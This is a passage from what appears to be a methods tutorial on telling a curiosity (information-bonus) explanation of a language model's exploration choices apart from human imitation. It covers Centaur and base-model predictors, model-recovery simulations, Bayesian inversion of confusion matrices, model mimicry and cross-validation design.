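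When a commercial model's probabilities aren't available, the researcher can ask the model to state them in words. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) calculates expected information gain from beliefs stated this way and uses it to select scientific experiments. On 512 test episodes in each of three domains, two versions of this method gained about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that picked an experiment when prompted. A model's own choice of experiment can evidently miss much of the available information. This helps researchers test a curiosity model, because a bonus calculated from beliefs predicts choices that the language model may not make.

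### A weak competitor: fixed human weights

The simplest imitation predictor is a curiosity model with weights fixed at values fitted to people. It predicts what a person with typical weights would do, and no part of it is fitted to the language model's behavior.

Its main weakness is that weights fitted to people in one task may not suit another. Binz and colleagues tried something similar when testing Centaur, the language model they trained on human choices. They fitted a standard psychological model to people playing the two-machine horizon task, then used it unchanged to predict people's choices in Maggie's farm, a three-option version. The model's average penalty was 0.98 nats per choice, not far below the 1.10 nats for treating all three options as equally likely. Centaur's penalty was 0.42 nats, although its training included no three-option slot-machine tasks.

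A competitor this poor can make the curiosity explanation look better supported than it is. Suppose a language model picks B a third of the time, and a person with typical weights would pick it a quarter of the time. A curiosity model with adjustable weights can fit the 1/3, which gains it 0.017 nats per choice and puts it 3 nats ahead after about 170 choices. The researcher might report strong evidence for curiosity, although the result shows only that the language model differs from a typical person. A predictor that accounted for the kind of text on the page might also have predicted 1/3, leaving the curiosity model with no lead.

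### Networks trained on people's choices

A network trained on many people's choices can capture habits that nobody has written into a formula. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this adds in the horizon task, using pooled data from earlier studies in which 1,392 participants aged 10 to 74 played 169,376 games.

In each game, one machine averaged 40 or 60 points and the other's average differed by 4 to 30 points. Individual rewards from each machine had a standard deviation of 8 points. After four dictated choices, split either two and two or three and one between the machines, the player had one free choice in a short game or six in a long one. The main analyses used only the first free choice, when players in short and long games had received the same amount of information and differed only in how many choices they had left.

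The standard curiosity model for this task is a logistic formula:

*P*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(Δ*R* + αΔ*I* + *B*)/η])

Δ*R* is the difference between the two machines' average payoffs so far, *B* is a preference for the left or right side, α is the information bonus and η is the decision noise. The formula is softmax in another notation, with a value weight of 1/η and an information weight of α/η. Its measure of information, Δ*I*, is crude because it doesn't depend on what the player believes about either machine. It is 1 if the player has seen less of machine *a*, −1 if more and 0 if the two are equal. Fitted to the pooled data, the model gave the usual result that both the information bonus and the decision noise were higher in long games.

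Luo and colleagues compared this logistic model of curiosity with seven kinds of neural network on games held out from training. They scored each by a pseudo-*R*², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the overall frequency of left and right choices and 1 for perfect prediction. The logistic model scored 0.217 and the networks scored between 0.312 and 0.385. The logistic model would have looked like a clear success if it had been compared only with the overall frequencies, but even a network with two hidden units beat it. The penalty per choice was 0.543 nats for the logistic model and 0.426 nats for the best network, so about 26 choices are enough to give the network a lead of 3 nats.

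It is less clear that the networks learned much about exploration. Without information about who was playing, they predicted the choice correctly 81.1% of the time in short games and 73.1% in long ones. A single logistic model fitted to everybody was correct 80.7% and 73.2% of the time. The scores in the pseudo-*R*² comparison came from networks that were given the participant's identity. These reached 81.9% and 75.9%, about two percentage points better than logistic models fitted to each person separately. Much of the advantage may therefore come from learning individuals' habits.

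The study focused on the difference between short and long games. If people's choices in long games only look random because the logistic model is too simple, more flexible networks should predict them as accurately as choices in short games. But the networks were still less accurate on long games, by 8 points without participant identity and 6 points with it. The gap was 7.5 points when the team used only each person's first game, so learning over repeated games can't be the whole cause, and 5.4 points when the networks carried over information from earlier games. Within long games, choices became easier to predict as fewer remained, but even the last was harder to predict than the single choice in a short game.

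These results don't fully support the title. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the networks had no data on where people were looking or whether they were bored, either of which could produce choices that look random but aren't. But as far as anyone can predict people's choices, the extra variability is a real feature of human exploration, so a good imitator should reproduce it. A curiosity model with the same two weights for all games can't capture how variability changes with the number of choices left. The researcher can fit separate weights for short and long games, as Luo and colleagues did, but the model then describes the extra variability without explaining it.

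### Why the network already contains the curiosity model

If people in this task choose by softmax with an information bonus, the best predictor of their choices makes the same predictions as the curiosity model, just as the best predictor of Thompson samplers makes the same predictions as Thompson sampling. If people also have other habits, such as switching sides after a bad payoff, the network can learn those too. Given enough data, the network should never predict people's choices much worse than the curiosity model does, and it will usually predict them better.

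This makes one result of a comparison more informative than the other. If the network best predicts a language model's choices, the language model explores much as people do. That is little evidence against a reward for information, because the human way of exploring may include one. A better fit by the curiosity model is more informative, provided the network was well trained for the task, because it shows that the language model departs from human behavior in the direction the formula predicts.

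Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur will probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including behavior that no serious theory of the mind allows, such as memories that become easier to retrieve as time passes. In their view, it models behavior without modeling cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur's 160 experiments are really one task, completing a story about another agent in an experiment. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's success on a two-stage decision task rests on a resemblance between outputs.

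These are strong objections to Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but they matter much less when it serves as an imitation predictor. A system that continues stories about people, with no built-in assumptions about how they think, is almost exactly what the imitation explanation describes. Centaur's flexibility is a problem only if it predicts better and someone takes that as proof that no reward for information was involved.

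### Centaur as a competitor

Centaur is a stronger imitator than a network built for one task because it takes the instructions and the whole record as text input. On participants whose data were not used in training, its average penalty was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of psychological models. On the horizon task, however, the psychological model did better, with a published average of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for Centaur and 0.52 for Llama. A researcher who wants the strongest available imitator therefore has to check which model predicts best on the task being studied.

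A more serious worry is that Centaur may not behave like people when it has to continue from its own choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's free choices in the horizon task about as well as a simple learning model did. But when it played by itself, it did not show the human difference between short and long games. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's information bonus was close to people's. The two findings may be compatible, because an average bonus can look human even if it doesn't change with the number of choices left. However, researchers use the horizon task to test for that change.

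Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well and still play badly. A player might pick one machine until its payoffs collapse and then move to the other. A model that always forecasts a repeat of the last choice will be right on nearly every turn, but it will never switch when it plays by itself. In their version of this task, where the better machine changed after 50 turns, some runs of Centaur stayed with the wrong machine to the end.

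This matters because a competing model has to predict the next choice from a history that the language model under study produced, and that history may be unlike anything a person would have done. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) suggests that Centaur's simulations remained useful in one case slightly outside its training because the task was closely related to one it had trained on, gave no feedback, and had independent trials. Exploration tasks have feedback, and each choice depends on earlier ones. In a learning game about mixing potions, many people test the ingredients in the order they appear on the screen, but none of the models in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) did.

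Some critics have also suspected that Centaur-style models take a shortcut, predicting choices from the sequence of past choices and ignoring the rest of the text. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this by training fourteen smaller language models on the same experiments and then removing parts of the text. Across 27 experiments and eight of the models, predictions kept 84% of their advantage over chance without the instructions. When they replaced what participants saw and the outcomes they received with vague placeholders, predictions were worse than chance. On average, then, the models use this content, though the shortcut could still matter in particular tasks.

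In the same work, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments if training could adjust enough of the network, which makes a tuned imitator much easier to build. Size mattered more on 18 unfamiliar experiments, where the largest model in each family did best and the penalties of the eight main models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats.

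*Cross-Centaur* (2026) refines this approach further by predicting a person's choices in one experiment from their record in another. In its same-task tests, it beat Centaur by 0.11 nats. If a researcher applies this method to a language model and supplies a record of the model's own earlier choices, the predictor may pick up any curiosity those choices reflect. Its forecasts would then no longer be based purely on what a human would do.

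### The base model's own probabilities

The imitation explanation is about the people who wrote the training text, and very few of them were taking part in psychology experiments. If the language model under study has been post-trained, the closest available predictor of what those writers would write is usually its base model. The researcher gives the base model the same record as plain text, reads the probabilities it assigns to the names of the options, and rescales them to add up to 1.

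Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this choice in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They scored many language models on Psych-201, a collection of about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But among the instruction-following models in the Qwen family, the difference grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Adding a description of the participant, such as age and nationality, barely changed the predictions, so telling a post-trained model whom to imitate is a poor substitute for using its base model.

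Tuned models still do better on familiar tasks. Oh and Gobet scored the base model Qwen3-14B on five sets of horizon task data, and tuning lowered its averages from between 0.24 and 0.65 nats per choice to between 0.15 and 0.58. But on the 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of the fourteen tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3-14B. So the base model is the stronger competitor where the task is new or resembles ordinary writing, and a tuned one may be stronger on a standard laboratory task. A curiosity model has to beat both to show that it explains the data better than imitation does.

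For a fair comparison with the curiosity model, the base model's forecasts should also be adjustable to fit the data. Its raw probabilities may be too extreme or too even, and it may give the letter A too much probability for reasons unrelated to the task. The researcher can average each option's probability over versions with the letters swapped, then raise the averages to a power λ and rescale them. A λ above 1 sharpens the forecast and a λ below 1 flattens it. The forecast may also depend on whether the same record appears as a forum post or as a laboratory transcript.

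A base model's probabilities are no use as the imitation model if that same base model is the one under study. Its choices are sampled from those probabilities, so the imitation model is guaranteed to fit as well as any model can. The researcher then needs an independent prediction of human behavior, for example from a base model trained on other text or from people who complete the same documents.

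Putting both explanations into one formula shows what the information bonus adds to the base model's forecast *q*:

*P*(*a*) ∝ *q*(*a*)^λ × exp[*wI*(*a*)]

With *w* at 0, this is pure imitation. Suppose the base model gives the untried option B a probability of 1/4 and the post-trained model picks it a third of the time. If λ is 1, an information weight of about 3.4 accounts for the difference. A λ of 0.63 with no information weight also accounts for it, because lowering λ flattens the forecast and raises B's share. To tell these apart, the researcher needs histories in which the base model already favors the less familiar option. Flattening the forecast would make that option less likely, while a reward for information would make it more likely.

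If the base model already gives B a probability of 1/3, the formula fits with *w* = 0 and λ = 1. The choices then provide no evidence that post-training added an interest in information. The base model may still have arrived at 1/3 by computing a reward for information.

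## Testing by simulation whether the analysis could tell them apart

A curiosity model and an imitation predictor can fit the same choices equally well. Researchers can use *model recovery* to check for this before they waste an experiment. They simulate the planned experiment with each candidate model, analyze the simulated choices as if they came from the language model under study, and count how often the analysis picks the model that produced them. This is easier than analyzing real choices, because one of the candidates is exactly right. If the analysis often picks the wrong model even in simulation, its results on real choices are weak evidence.

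### How many choices a small difference takes

A short calculation gives a first idea of the sample size. Suppose the curiosity model gives the more informative of two options a probability of 0.70 on every trial, and the imitation predictor gives it 0.66. If the curiosity model is right, the language model picks the informative option 70% of the time. Each of these picks adds ln(0.70/0.66), or 0.0588 nats, to the curiosity model's lead. Each of the other picks subtracts ln(0.34/0.30), or 0.1252 nats. The average gain per trial is

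0.70 × 0.0588 − 0.30 × 0.1252 = 0.0036 nats,

so a lead of 3 nats takes about 820 trials. If the imitation predictor's probability were 0.30 instead of 0.66, the average gain would be 0.34 nats, and nine trials would be enough.

These are averages, and individual experiments vary widely around them. With 820 trials in the first case or nine in the second, the imitation predictor comes out ahead in about one experiment in ten, even though the curiosity model generated every choice. Only about half of the experiments reach 3 nats, and a 90% chance of reaching it requires about 2,200 trials in the first case and 22 in the second.

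Statistical *power* is the chance of detecting a real difference. In 2025, Piray proposed a general way to calculate it for model comparisons and suggested that many earlier studies in psychology and neuroscience had too little power, according to one reply, *Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray’s power analysis for computational model selection*. Another reply, *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, notes that recovery tests are now common but that researchers have little consensus on how to analyze power.

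The calculation above also assumes that both models' probabilities are fixed. In a real comparison, the researcher fits each model's parameters to the data, and the probabilities change with the history of choices and payoffs. Simulation can account for both the fitting and the changing probabilities.

### Running the recovery test

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which begins with choosing values for each model's adjustable numbers. These values matter because two models can behave very differently at some values and almost identically at others. Wilson and Collins advise using values that match those fitted to the real data, or those in earlier studies if there are no data yet. For a completely new model, they suggest trying as wide a range as possible. A researcher testing for curiosity should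 therefore simulate information weights consistent with a pilot run of the language model, since a very large weight would make curiosity unrealistically easy to recognize.

A stricter option is to use the values at which the candidates are hardest to separate, because a test that succeeds there should also succeed under easier conditions. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* did this with models of brain activity, choosing settings at which the outputs of two rival models had an average correlation of 0.94.

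The simulated choices need a realistic amount of noise too. Suppose the researcher doubles all the weights in both models, which makes their choices less random. The probabilities of 0.70 and 0.66 become 0.84 and 0.79, and a lead of 3 nats appears to take about 310 trials instead of 820. An experiment with 310 trials would be much too small for the real, noisier choices.

With a language model, the amount of noise depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the program draws each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, so 820 repeats of one prompt provide little more information than a single run. The simulation has to use the same temperature and the same number of different prompts as the experiment.

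Each candidate then plays the exact task the language model will face, with the same payoffs and number of trials. It has to continue from its own choices, so if a simulated player picks B, the researcher generates a result for B, and the next forecast must take that result into account. When the candidate is a base model's forecast, the researcher draws a choice from the adjusted probabilities, adds the choice and its result to the transcript, and then records the base model's next forecast.

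The researcher then fits every candidate to every simulated dataset from scratch, using the code that will later analyze the real data. The simulated analysis should include every decision that the real analysis leaves open. If the researcher plans to try five curiosity formulas on the real data and keep the best, they have to do the same for each simulated dataset.

The last step is to count the winners in a *confusion matrix*. It has a row for each model that generated data and a column for each candidate, and each cell gives the proportion of the row's datasets that the column's candidate won. If recovery is perfect, every cell on the diagonal is 100%. With 100 datasets per model, an estimated proportion of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

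The researcher can use the same simulations to check whether fitting recovers the adjustable numbers used to generate the data. If a larger information weight affects choices in much the same way as more noise, the fit may return either. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), which fitted a single model to how people and language models sample information, checked for this problem by changing one number at a time. Lowering a memory setting made only the final answers worse, while lowering either of two other numbers made only the sampling worse. Such separate effects make the numbers easier to estimate.

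### From a win to a probability

A confusion matrix gives the probability that the analysis picks the curiosity model when that model generated the data. After a real experiment, the researcher knows which model the analysis picked and needs the reverse, the probability that the curiosity model generated the data given that the analysis picked it.

Suppose the analysis picks the curiosity model for 90% of the datasets simulated from that model and for 40% of those simulated from the imitation predictor. If the two explanations are equally plausible beforehand, we can expect equal numbers of datasets from each, say 100. The analysis then picks the curiosity model for 90 of the first hundred and 40 of the second, so 90 of those 130 picks are correct, or 69%. If curiosity has a prior probability of only 20%, the 200 datasets would instead include 40 from the curiosity model and 160 from the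 imitation predictor. The analysis would pick the curiosity model for 36 of the 40 and 64 of the 160, so only 36% of those picks would be correct.

This is Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prior probability of curiosity, then

*P*(curiosity | curiosity wins) = 0.90*p* / [0.90*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)].

A win for the imitation predictor is more informative. It wins on 60% of the datasets simulated from the imitation model and 10% of those simulated from the curiosity model. A win therefore implies an 86% probability of imitation if the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, and 96% if curiosity had a prior probability of 20%.

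Knowing only that the analysis favored curiosity multiplies the odds of curiosity over imitation by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, which is 0.81 nats of evidence. Four independent experiments that all favored curiosity would multiply the odds by about 26, but only if they shared no fault that the simulations left out.

Wilson and Collins call the table of these reversed probabilities the *inversion matrix*, and their example shows how much it can differ from the confusion matrix. They simulated five models 100 times each, with randomly drawn settings, some of them very noisy. In each simulation, the model chose 1,000 times between two slot machines that paid out 20% and 80% of the time. The simplest model chose at random, with a fixed preference for one machine. The most complex had four adjustable numbers and combined learning from payoffs with a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

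The analysis always identified the simplest model when that model had generated the data, but it identified the most complex one only 30% of the time. When the simplest model won, the probability that it had generated the data was only 54%, compared with 97% when the most complex model won. A player simulated with a complex model and a lot of noise looks much like someone pressing buttons at random, and the scoring penalized extra adjustable numbers, so the simplest model often won on data that other models had generated. When Wilson and Collins reduced the noise, the models became much easier to tell apart.

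### When one adjustable number closes the gap

Suppose the more informative option always appears second on the screen, and the researcher lets the imitation predictor have a bias toward the second option. Adding 0.184 to that option's log-odds raises its probability from 0.66 to 0.70. The imitation predictor then makes the same forecast as the curiosity model, and the difference of 0.0036 nats per trial between them disappears. Randomizing the order of the options prevents this, because the bias would then favor the less informative option half the time. But the forecasts would still match if the researcher let the imitation predictor sharpen its probabilities by raising them to a power of about 1.28 and renormalizing.

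Analysts usually subtract a penalty from the score for each adjustable number, since an extra number can only improve the fit to the data it was fitted on. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 nat per number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of trials, which is 3.35 nats for 820 trials. The table gives results for the example with 820 trials, even prior odds and an imitation predictor whose true bias is zero.

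| Treatment of the imitation predictor's bias | Curiosity wins on its own data | Curiosity wins on the imitation predictor's data | Probability of curiosity after a curiosity win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 90% | 11% | 89% |
| Fitted, no penalty | 0% | 0% | no wins |
| Fitted, AIC | 84% | 15% | 85% |
| Fitted, BIC | 99% | 55% | 64% |

Without a penalty, the curiosity model can at best tie with the imitation predictor, whose fitted bias always matches the observed frequency. With BIC, the curiosity model wins on almost all the datasets it generated, but the next column makes that result less impressive. One of the two penalties may suit a given pair of models better, so Wilson and Collins recommend trying another when recovery is poor. But no penalty helps if the imitation predictor's true bias is 0.184, because the two models then generate identical data.

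Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) proposed a way to handle one model's ability to mimic another in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*. Their method measures how much better one model fits the real data than the other, and compares this lead with the leads typically found in data generated by each model. McArthur and Humphries (2021) describe the steps in *Multi-model mimicry for model selection according to generalised goodness-of-fit criteria*. The researcher randomly samples the real data with replacement to make a dataset of the same size, then fits both models to it. Each fitted model generates a new dataset. The researcher then fits both models to each new dataset and records the lead.

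Repeating this several hundred times produces two distributions of leads, one for each generating model. The researcher then selects the model under which the real lead is more likely. If the real lead is common in both distributions, it doesn't settle which model is better, while a lead that is rare in both suggests that neither model is adequate. In exploration tasks, the researcher should resample whole games, because choices within a game depend on each other.

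In the 820-trial example, when the bias is fitted without a penalty, the imitation predictor leads by 0.5 nats on average if the curiosity model generated the data, and by about 3.6 nats if an unbiased imitation predictor generated them. A 0.5-nat lead for the imitation predictor in the real data would therefore be about what the curiosity model would produce.

That conclusion depends on simulating an imitation predictor with no bias. The steps above take the bias from the real data, which brings the simulated imitation predictor's choices close to 70%. Its average lead then falls to about 1.5 nats, and the two distributions overlap heavily. In *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, Schultheis and Naidu (2014) found in simulations that cross-fitting corrected for differences in flexibility only when the parameters were chosen without using the data. For the curiosity comparison,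 this means deciding in advance how much bias or sharpening is plausible in an imitator.

### When one model contains the other

The combined formula from the previous section reduces to pure imitation when the information weight is zero, and an analysis can miss a small weight. If the options differ by 0.118 nats of information, as in the earlier slot-machine example, a weight of about 1.6 raises the forecast probability of choosing the more informative option from 0.66 to 0.70. With 820 trials, a comparison using the BIC penalty still selects pure imitation in about 55% of simulations, even though every simulated choice included a reward for information.

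Studies of human subjects have had the same problem. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) found that its analysis often attributed data from its fullest model to a simpler one, probably because the full model contains all the simpler models' learning rules. Kolossa and Kopp (2016), in *Mind the Noise When Identifying Computational Models of Cognition from Brain Activity*, found that with very few data points the simplest of four models generally beat the one that had generated the data.

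Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) give enough detail in *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* to show how this affects what it means for a model to win. They studied people who worked out hidden causal connections by switching parts of a system on and off. In their favored model, a learner keeps one hypothesis at a time and makes small edits that tend to fit the recent evidence better. A null version makes small edits at random.

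To check whether the analysis could tell six models of people's judgments apart, the researchers simulated participants using the parameter values fitted to each real participant. The analysis recovered the right model in 74%, 82% and 75% of cases in three experiments, compared with 17% for guessing. It was much less reliable for the favored model in the earliest experiment. Of the 139 simulated participants who followed that model, the analysis selected it for only 50 and selected the random version for 72.

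In their results, a win for the favored model was more trustworthy than a win for the random version. The favored model won 52 times and was correct in 50 (96%), while the random version won 172 times and was correct in 82 (48%). Bramley and colleagues point out that some of the misclassified simulations came from participants whose edits were so random that the extra number wasn't worth including.

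*Transsaccadic working memory in healthy ageing and neurodegenerative disease* makes this point more generally. A complex model can generate data that a simple one explains just as well, and a good analysis should then choose the simple one, even though a recovery test counts this as an error. The paper also compares recovery testing to a power calculation, which is most useful before the data are collected. It argues that what matters afterwards is whether the real data strongly favor one model.

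This is a reasonable defense of the simpler model as a description, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a language model has any reward for information. A win for pure imitation is evidence against such a reward only if the analysis would have detected one. The researcher should therefore simulate data with several information weights and report the smallest weight that the analysis reliably detects. Recovery testing is still useful after data collection, because it can expose coding errors and a biased scoring rule, either of which can give one model a large lead in real data.

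### Twenty vision networks and millions of judgments

Larger datasets solve the problem only if the candidates remain different after fitting. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested this with a task in which people saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. The candidates were 20 neural networks trained on images. Each network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and photographs with similar lists count as similar. Researchers often fit a large table of weights that remixes these numbers so that the network's similarities match people's judgments as closely as possible.

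Avitan and Golan first fitted all 20 networks to about 4.5 million human judgments. A participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants 67.8% of the time, so they adjusted each network's randomness until its simulated answers were equally predictable. They then used one network at a time to generate answers, fitted the weights of all 20 from scratch to predict them, and selected the network that best predicted answers about new images. They repeated this 30 times for each network, which gave 600 simulated comparisons at each sample size.

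Guessing would have picked the right network 5% of the time. The analysis did better, but with a few thousand answers for fitting, it was right less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 answers, a typical size for such experiments, it was still right less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, more than almost any laboratory collects, it was right less than 80% of the time, and its accuracy had leveled off.

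Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly ranked first on data that other networks had generated. In a confusion matrix, a candidate like this appears as a column with high values all the way down. A win on real data is weak evidence for such a candidate, because it wins whichever candidate generated the data.

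The number of adjustable weights could not explain the failures, because recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan gave every network the same number. A penalty for each adjustable weight, like those in the table above, would therefore not have fixed the failures. Recovery depended more on how far fitting had changed a network's pattern of similarities. Networks that had to change a lot to match people generated answers that their rivals could predict relatively well. Recovery was also worse for networks whose fitted patterns varied along many independent dimensions.

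Fitting all the networks to the same human judgments had made them behave more alike. When Avitan and Golan restricted the fitting, they identified the right network more often, but the networks predicted human judgments less well. Choosing the fitting method with the most accurate predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that was worst at identifying the right network.

The percentages don't carry over directly to a comparison of curiosity with imitation, which may have only two candidates and far fewer adjustable numbers. The same mechanism still applies, because an imitation predictor tuned on the language model's own choices can also fit the effects of any curiosity behind them. Even broad categories of network became hard to separate after fitting. Avitan and Golan added ten networks and checked only whether the winner had the same type of training, such as training with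 labels or with captions, as the network that generated the data. It did 73.7% of the time at the largest sample size.

Simulations with little noise can hide these problems. Avitan and Golan cite an earlier study by Han and colleagues that used the networks' exact internal activity as data, with no noise. A similar fitting method identified most of the networks when the true one was among the candidates. Someone who had seen only that test might have thought the method was reliable on human data.

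### When the true process is missing

A recovery test always includes the model that generated the data, but a comparison on real data may leave it out. Wilson and Collins raise this problem because a comparison only shows which of the chosen candidates fits best. A language model might, for example, pick the option mentioned most recently, or follow a rule that no one has thought of.

One model can lead the other by a wide margin even when both are wrong. Suppose the language model picks at random between the two options, regardless of the payoffs. The curiosity model still predicts the informative option with probability 0.70, and the imitation predictor with probability 0.66. Because 0.66 is closer to one half, the imitation predictor gains about 0.033 nats per trial. After 820 trials it leads by 27 nats, which would look like overwhelming evidence that the language model imitates human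 writers. Assigning each option a probability of 0.5 would have predicted the choices better than either model, with an average penalty of 0.693 nats per choice against 0.747 for the imitation predictor. Adding a few crude alternatives to the candidates, such as random choice and a fixed preference for one position, catches this kind of error with little extra work.

Simulating the best-fitting model and comparing its choices with the real ones can expose subtler errors. Wilson and Collins simulated a task with three pictures and three buttons, in which one button was correct for two of the pictures. A "blind" player that couldn't see the pictures learned to press that button and was right about two-thirds of the time. They then fitted its choices with a model of a player that could see the pictures. This wrong model predicted the blind player's choices well, and even gave them a higher average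 likelihood than it gave the choices of a sighted but noisier player. But when they simulated the fitted model, it did much better at the task than the blind player had, which revealed the mistake.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* ran both kinds of check. In all 38 combinations of agent and condition, its fitted model predicted new choices better than the agent's overall choice frequencies did. This is a weak test, because choice frequencies ignore everything the agent has seen. The paper also simulated games from each fitted model and found that the simulated players ended up choosing answers about as well supported by the evidence as those the real players chose.

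Another precaution is to simulate data from a model that is left out of the candidates. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, did this to test Auto-Psych, a system in which AI agents write models of human judgment, design experiments and revise the models. They removed one established theory from the starting set, generated answers from it, and measured how closely the system's new models matched it across all possible questions. The new models were consistently closer to the missing theory than the best remaining established theory was. The system did even better with deliberately strange theories, such as one in which a sequence of coin flips looks more random the more heads it contains.

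A researcher comparing curiosity with imitation can use the same idea without automating it. They can simulate a player that follows neither candidate model, such as one that mixes Thompson sampling with always taking the higher expected payoff, and check which candidate predicts its choices better. If the curiosity model usually does, then its predicting the language model's choices better could simply mean that the imitation predictor was missing something.

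Adding trials is often the least efficient way to improve poor recovery. Prystawski and colleagues had their system choose the questions expected to provide the most information about which model was right, and a researcher can choose slot-machine histories the same way. A single trial on which the two explanations predict 0.70 and 0.30 provides about as much information as 93 trials on which they predict 0.70 and 0.66.

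## Comparing the models on held-out data

Extra adjustable numbers give a model an advantage on the data used to fit it, and AIC and BIC use a formula to correct for this. *Cross-validation* measures prediction directly by fitting each model to part of the data and scoring its forecasts on the rest.

### From a split to a score

Suppose a language model has made 200 choices in each of ten *configurations* of a two-option slot-machine task, which differ in their payoff rates and in the histories the model sees before it chooses. The researcher sets the first configuration aside and fits both explanations to the other nine. Fitting the curiosity model means finding the value weight and information weight that make those 1,800 choices most probable. Fitting an imitation predictor built on a base model may only require finding the power λ that sharpens or flattens its forecasts.

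The researcher then fixes these values and has each model forecast every choice in the first configuration from the history up to that point. A model's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the language model chose. If the curiosity model gave that option 0.62 and the imitation predictor gave it 0.55, the losses are 0.478 and 0.598 nats, so the curiosity model's loss is 0.120 nats lower. The researcher repeats the fitting and forecasting with each of the other configurations set aside, so that all 2,000 choices are forecast using parameters fitted without them.

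Any decision that depends on the data has to use only the fitting part. For example, a researcher with five curiosity formulas has to choose among them using the nine fitting configurations, and choose again each time the held-out configuration changes. Picking the formula with the best held-out score would turn the held-out data into fitting data.

A single overconfident forecast can also determine the result. If a base model gives an option a probability of 0.0001 and the language model chooses it, the imitation predictor loses 9.2 nats on that choice. Navarro (2019), in *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, describes the extreme case: a model that predicts success on every trial has a likelihood of zero after one failure, no matter how many successes there are. To prevent this, the researcher can assume in both models that a small share of choices are random. If that share is 2%,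 neither of two options can have a probability below 1%, and the largest possible loss on one choice is 4.6 nats.

### What to hold out

The most important decision is what to set aside, because it determines which new situations the score covers.

| Held out | What the score tests | What the fitting data still share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Single choices | Filling gaps in games the model has partly seen | The game, its payoffs and everything below |
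| Whole games or sessions | Predicting new runs of the same task | Wording, configuration and language model |
| Prompt wordings | Whether the fit survives a change of phrasing | The underlying decisions and the language model |
| Task configurations | New payoff rates, histories or numbers of options | The kind of task and the language model |
| Language models | Whether the same parameters describe another model | The task |
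| An entire task | Whether the parameters carry over to another kind of decision | The language model |

Holding out single choices supports very little beyond the games already played. Claiming that one language model seeks information in slot-machine tasks requires testing it on held-out task configurations, and extending that claim to language models in general also requires testing on held-out models.

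Held-out wordings can also help separate the two explanations. A base model's forecast may change when the same record appears as a forum post instead of a laboratory transcript. A curiosity model calculated from an ideal reader's beliefs gives the same forecast for both, because both contain the same information. If the language model's choices shift with the wording, only the imitation predictor of these two can predict the shift. A curiosity model that uses the language model's own measured beliefs might also predict it, if the wording changes those beliefs.

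Some experiments vary both the language model and the configuration. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, faced the equivalent problem with brain recordings from several people who saw several images. They point out that a *t*-test on each person's difference in scores accounts only for variation between people, so it doesn't justify conclusions about new images. They therefore hold out people and images at the same time.

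They estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement. Resampling language models and configurations at once counts the measurement noise three times. To correct for this, they also resample each factor alone, add those two variances, double the sum and subtract the variance obtained by resampling both. Suppose language models contribute a variance of 1, configurations 4 and noise 2. Resampling models alone gives about 3, configurations alone about 6, and both about 11. The corrected estimate is 2 × (3 + 6) − 11 = 7, which is the true total.

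### Leaks between the two parts

Choices within a game are not independent. If the researcher holds out choice 5 but fits to choice 6, the fitting data still include choice 5 and its payoff as part of the history before choice 6. A model with two weights can hardly use this information, but a neural network trained on the choices might. A language model may also settle on a plan early in a game, such as trying each machine twice, which makes its choices in that game correlated. Holding out whole games prevents both problems.

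Another leak occurs when the language model writes out its reasoning before it chooses. If the imitation predictor's input includes a sentence like "C has the least data, so I'll pick C", the predictor can forecast the choice without predicting anything about exploration. The input therefore has to end before the reasoning starts.

Repeated runs of one language model are not independent subjects. Fifty runs of the same prompt are draws from the same probabilities, so they provide a lot of evidence about that model on that prompt but almost none about other models. Animal researchers have a similar problem with littermates, which tend to resemble each other. *Improving basic and translational science by accounting for litter-to-litter variation* warns that poor statistical practice can increase both false positives and false negatives. Different versions of one company's model may also resemble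 each other, since they often share training data.

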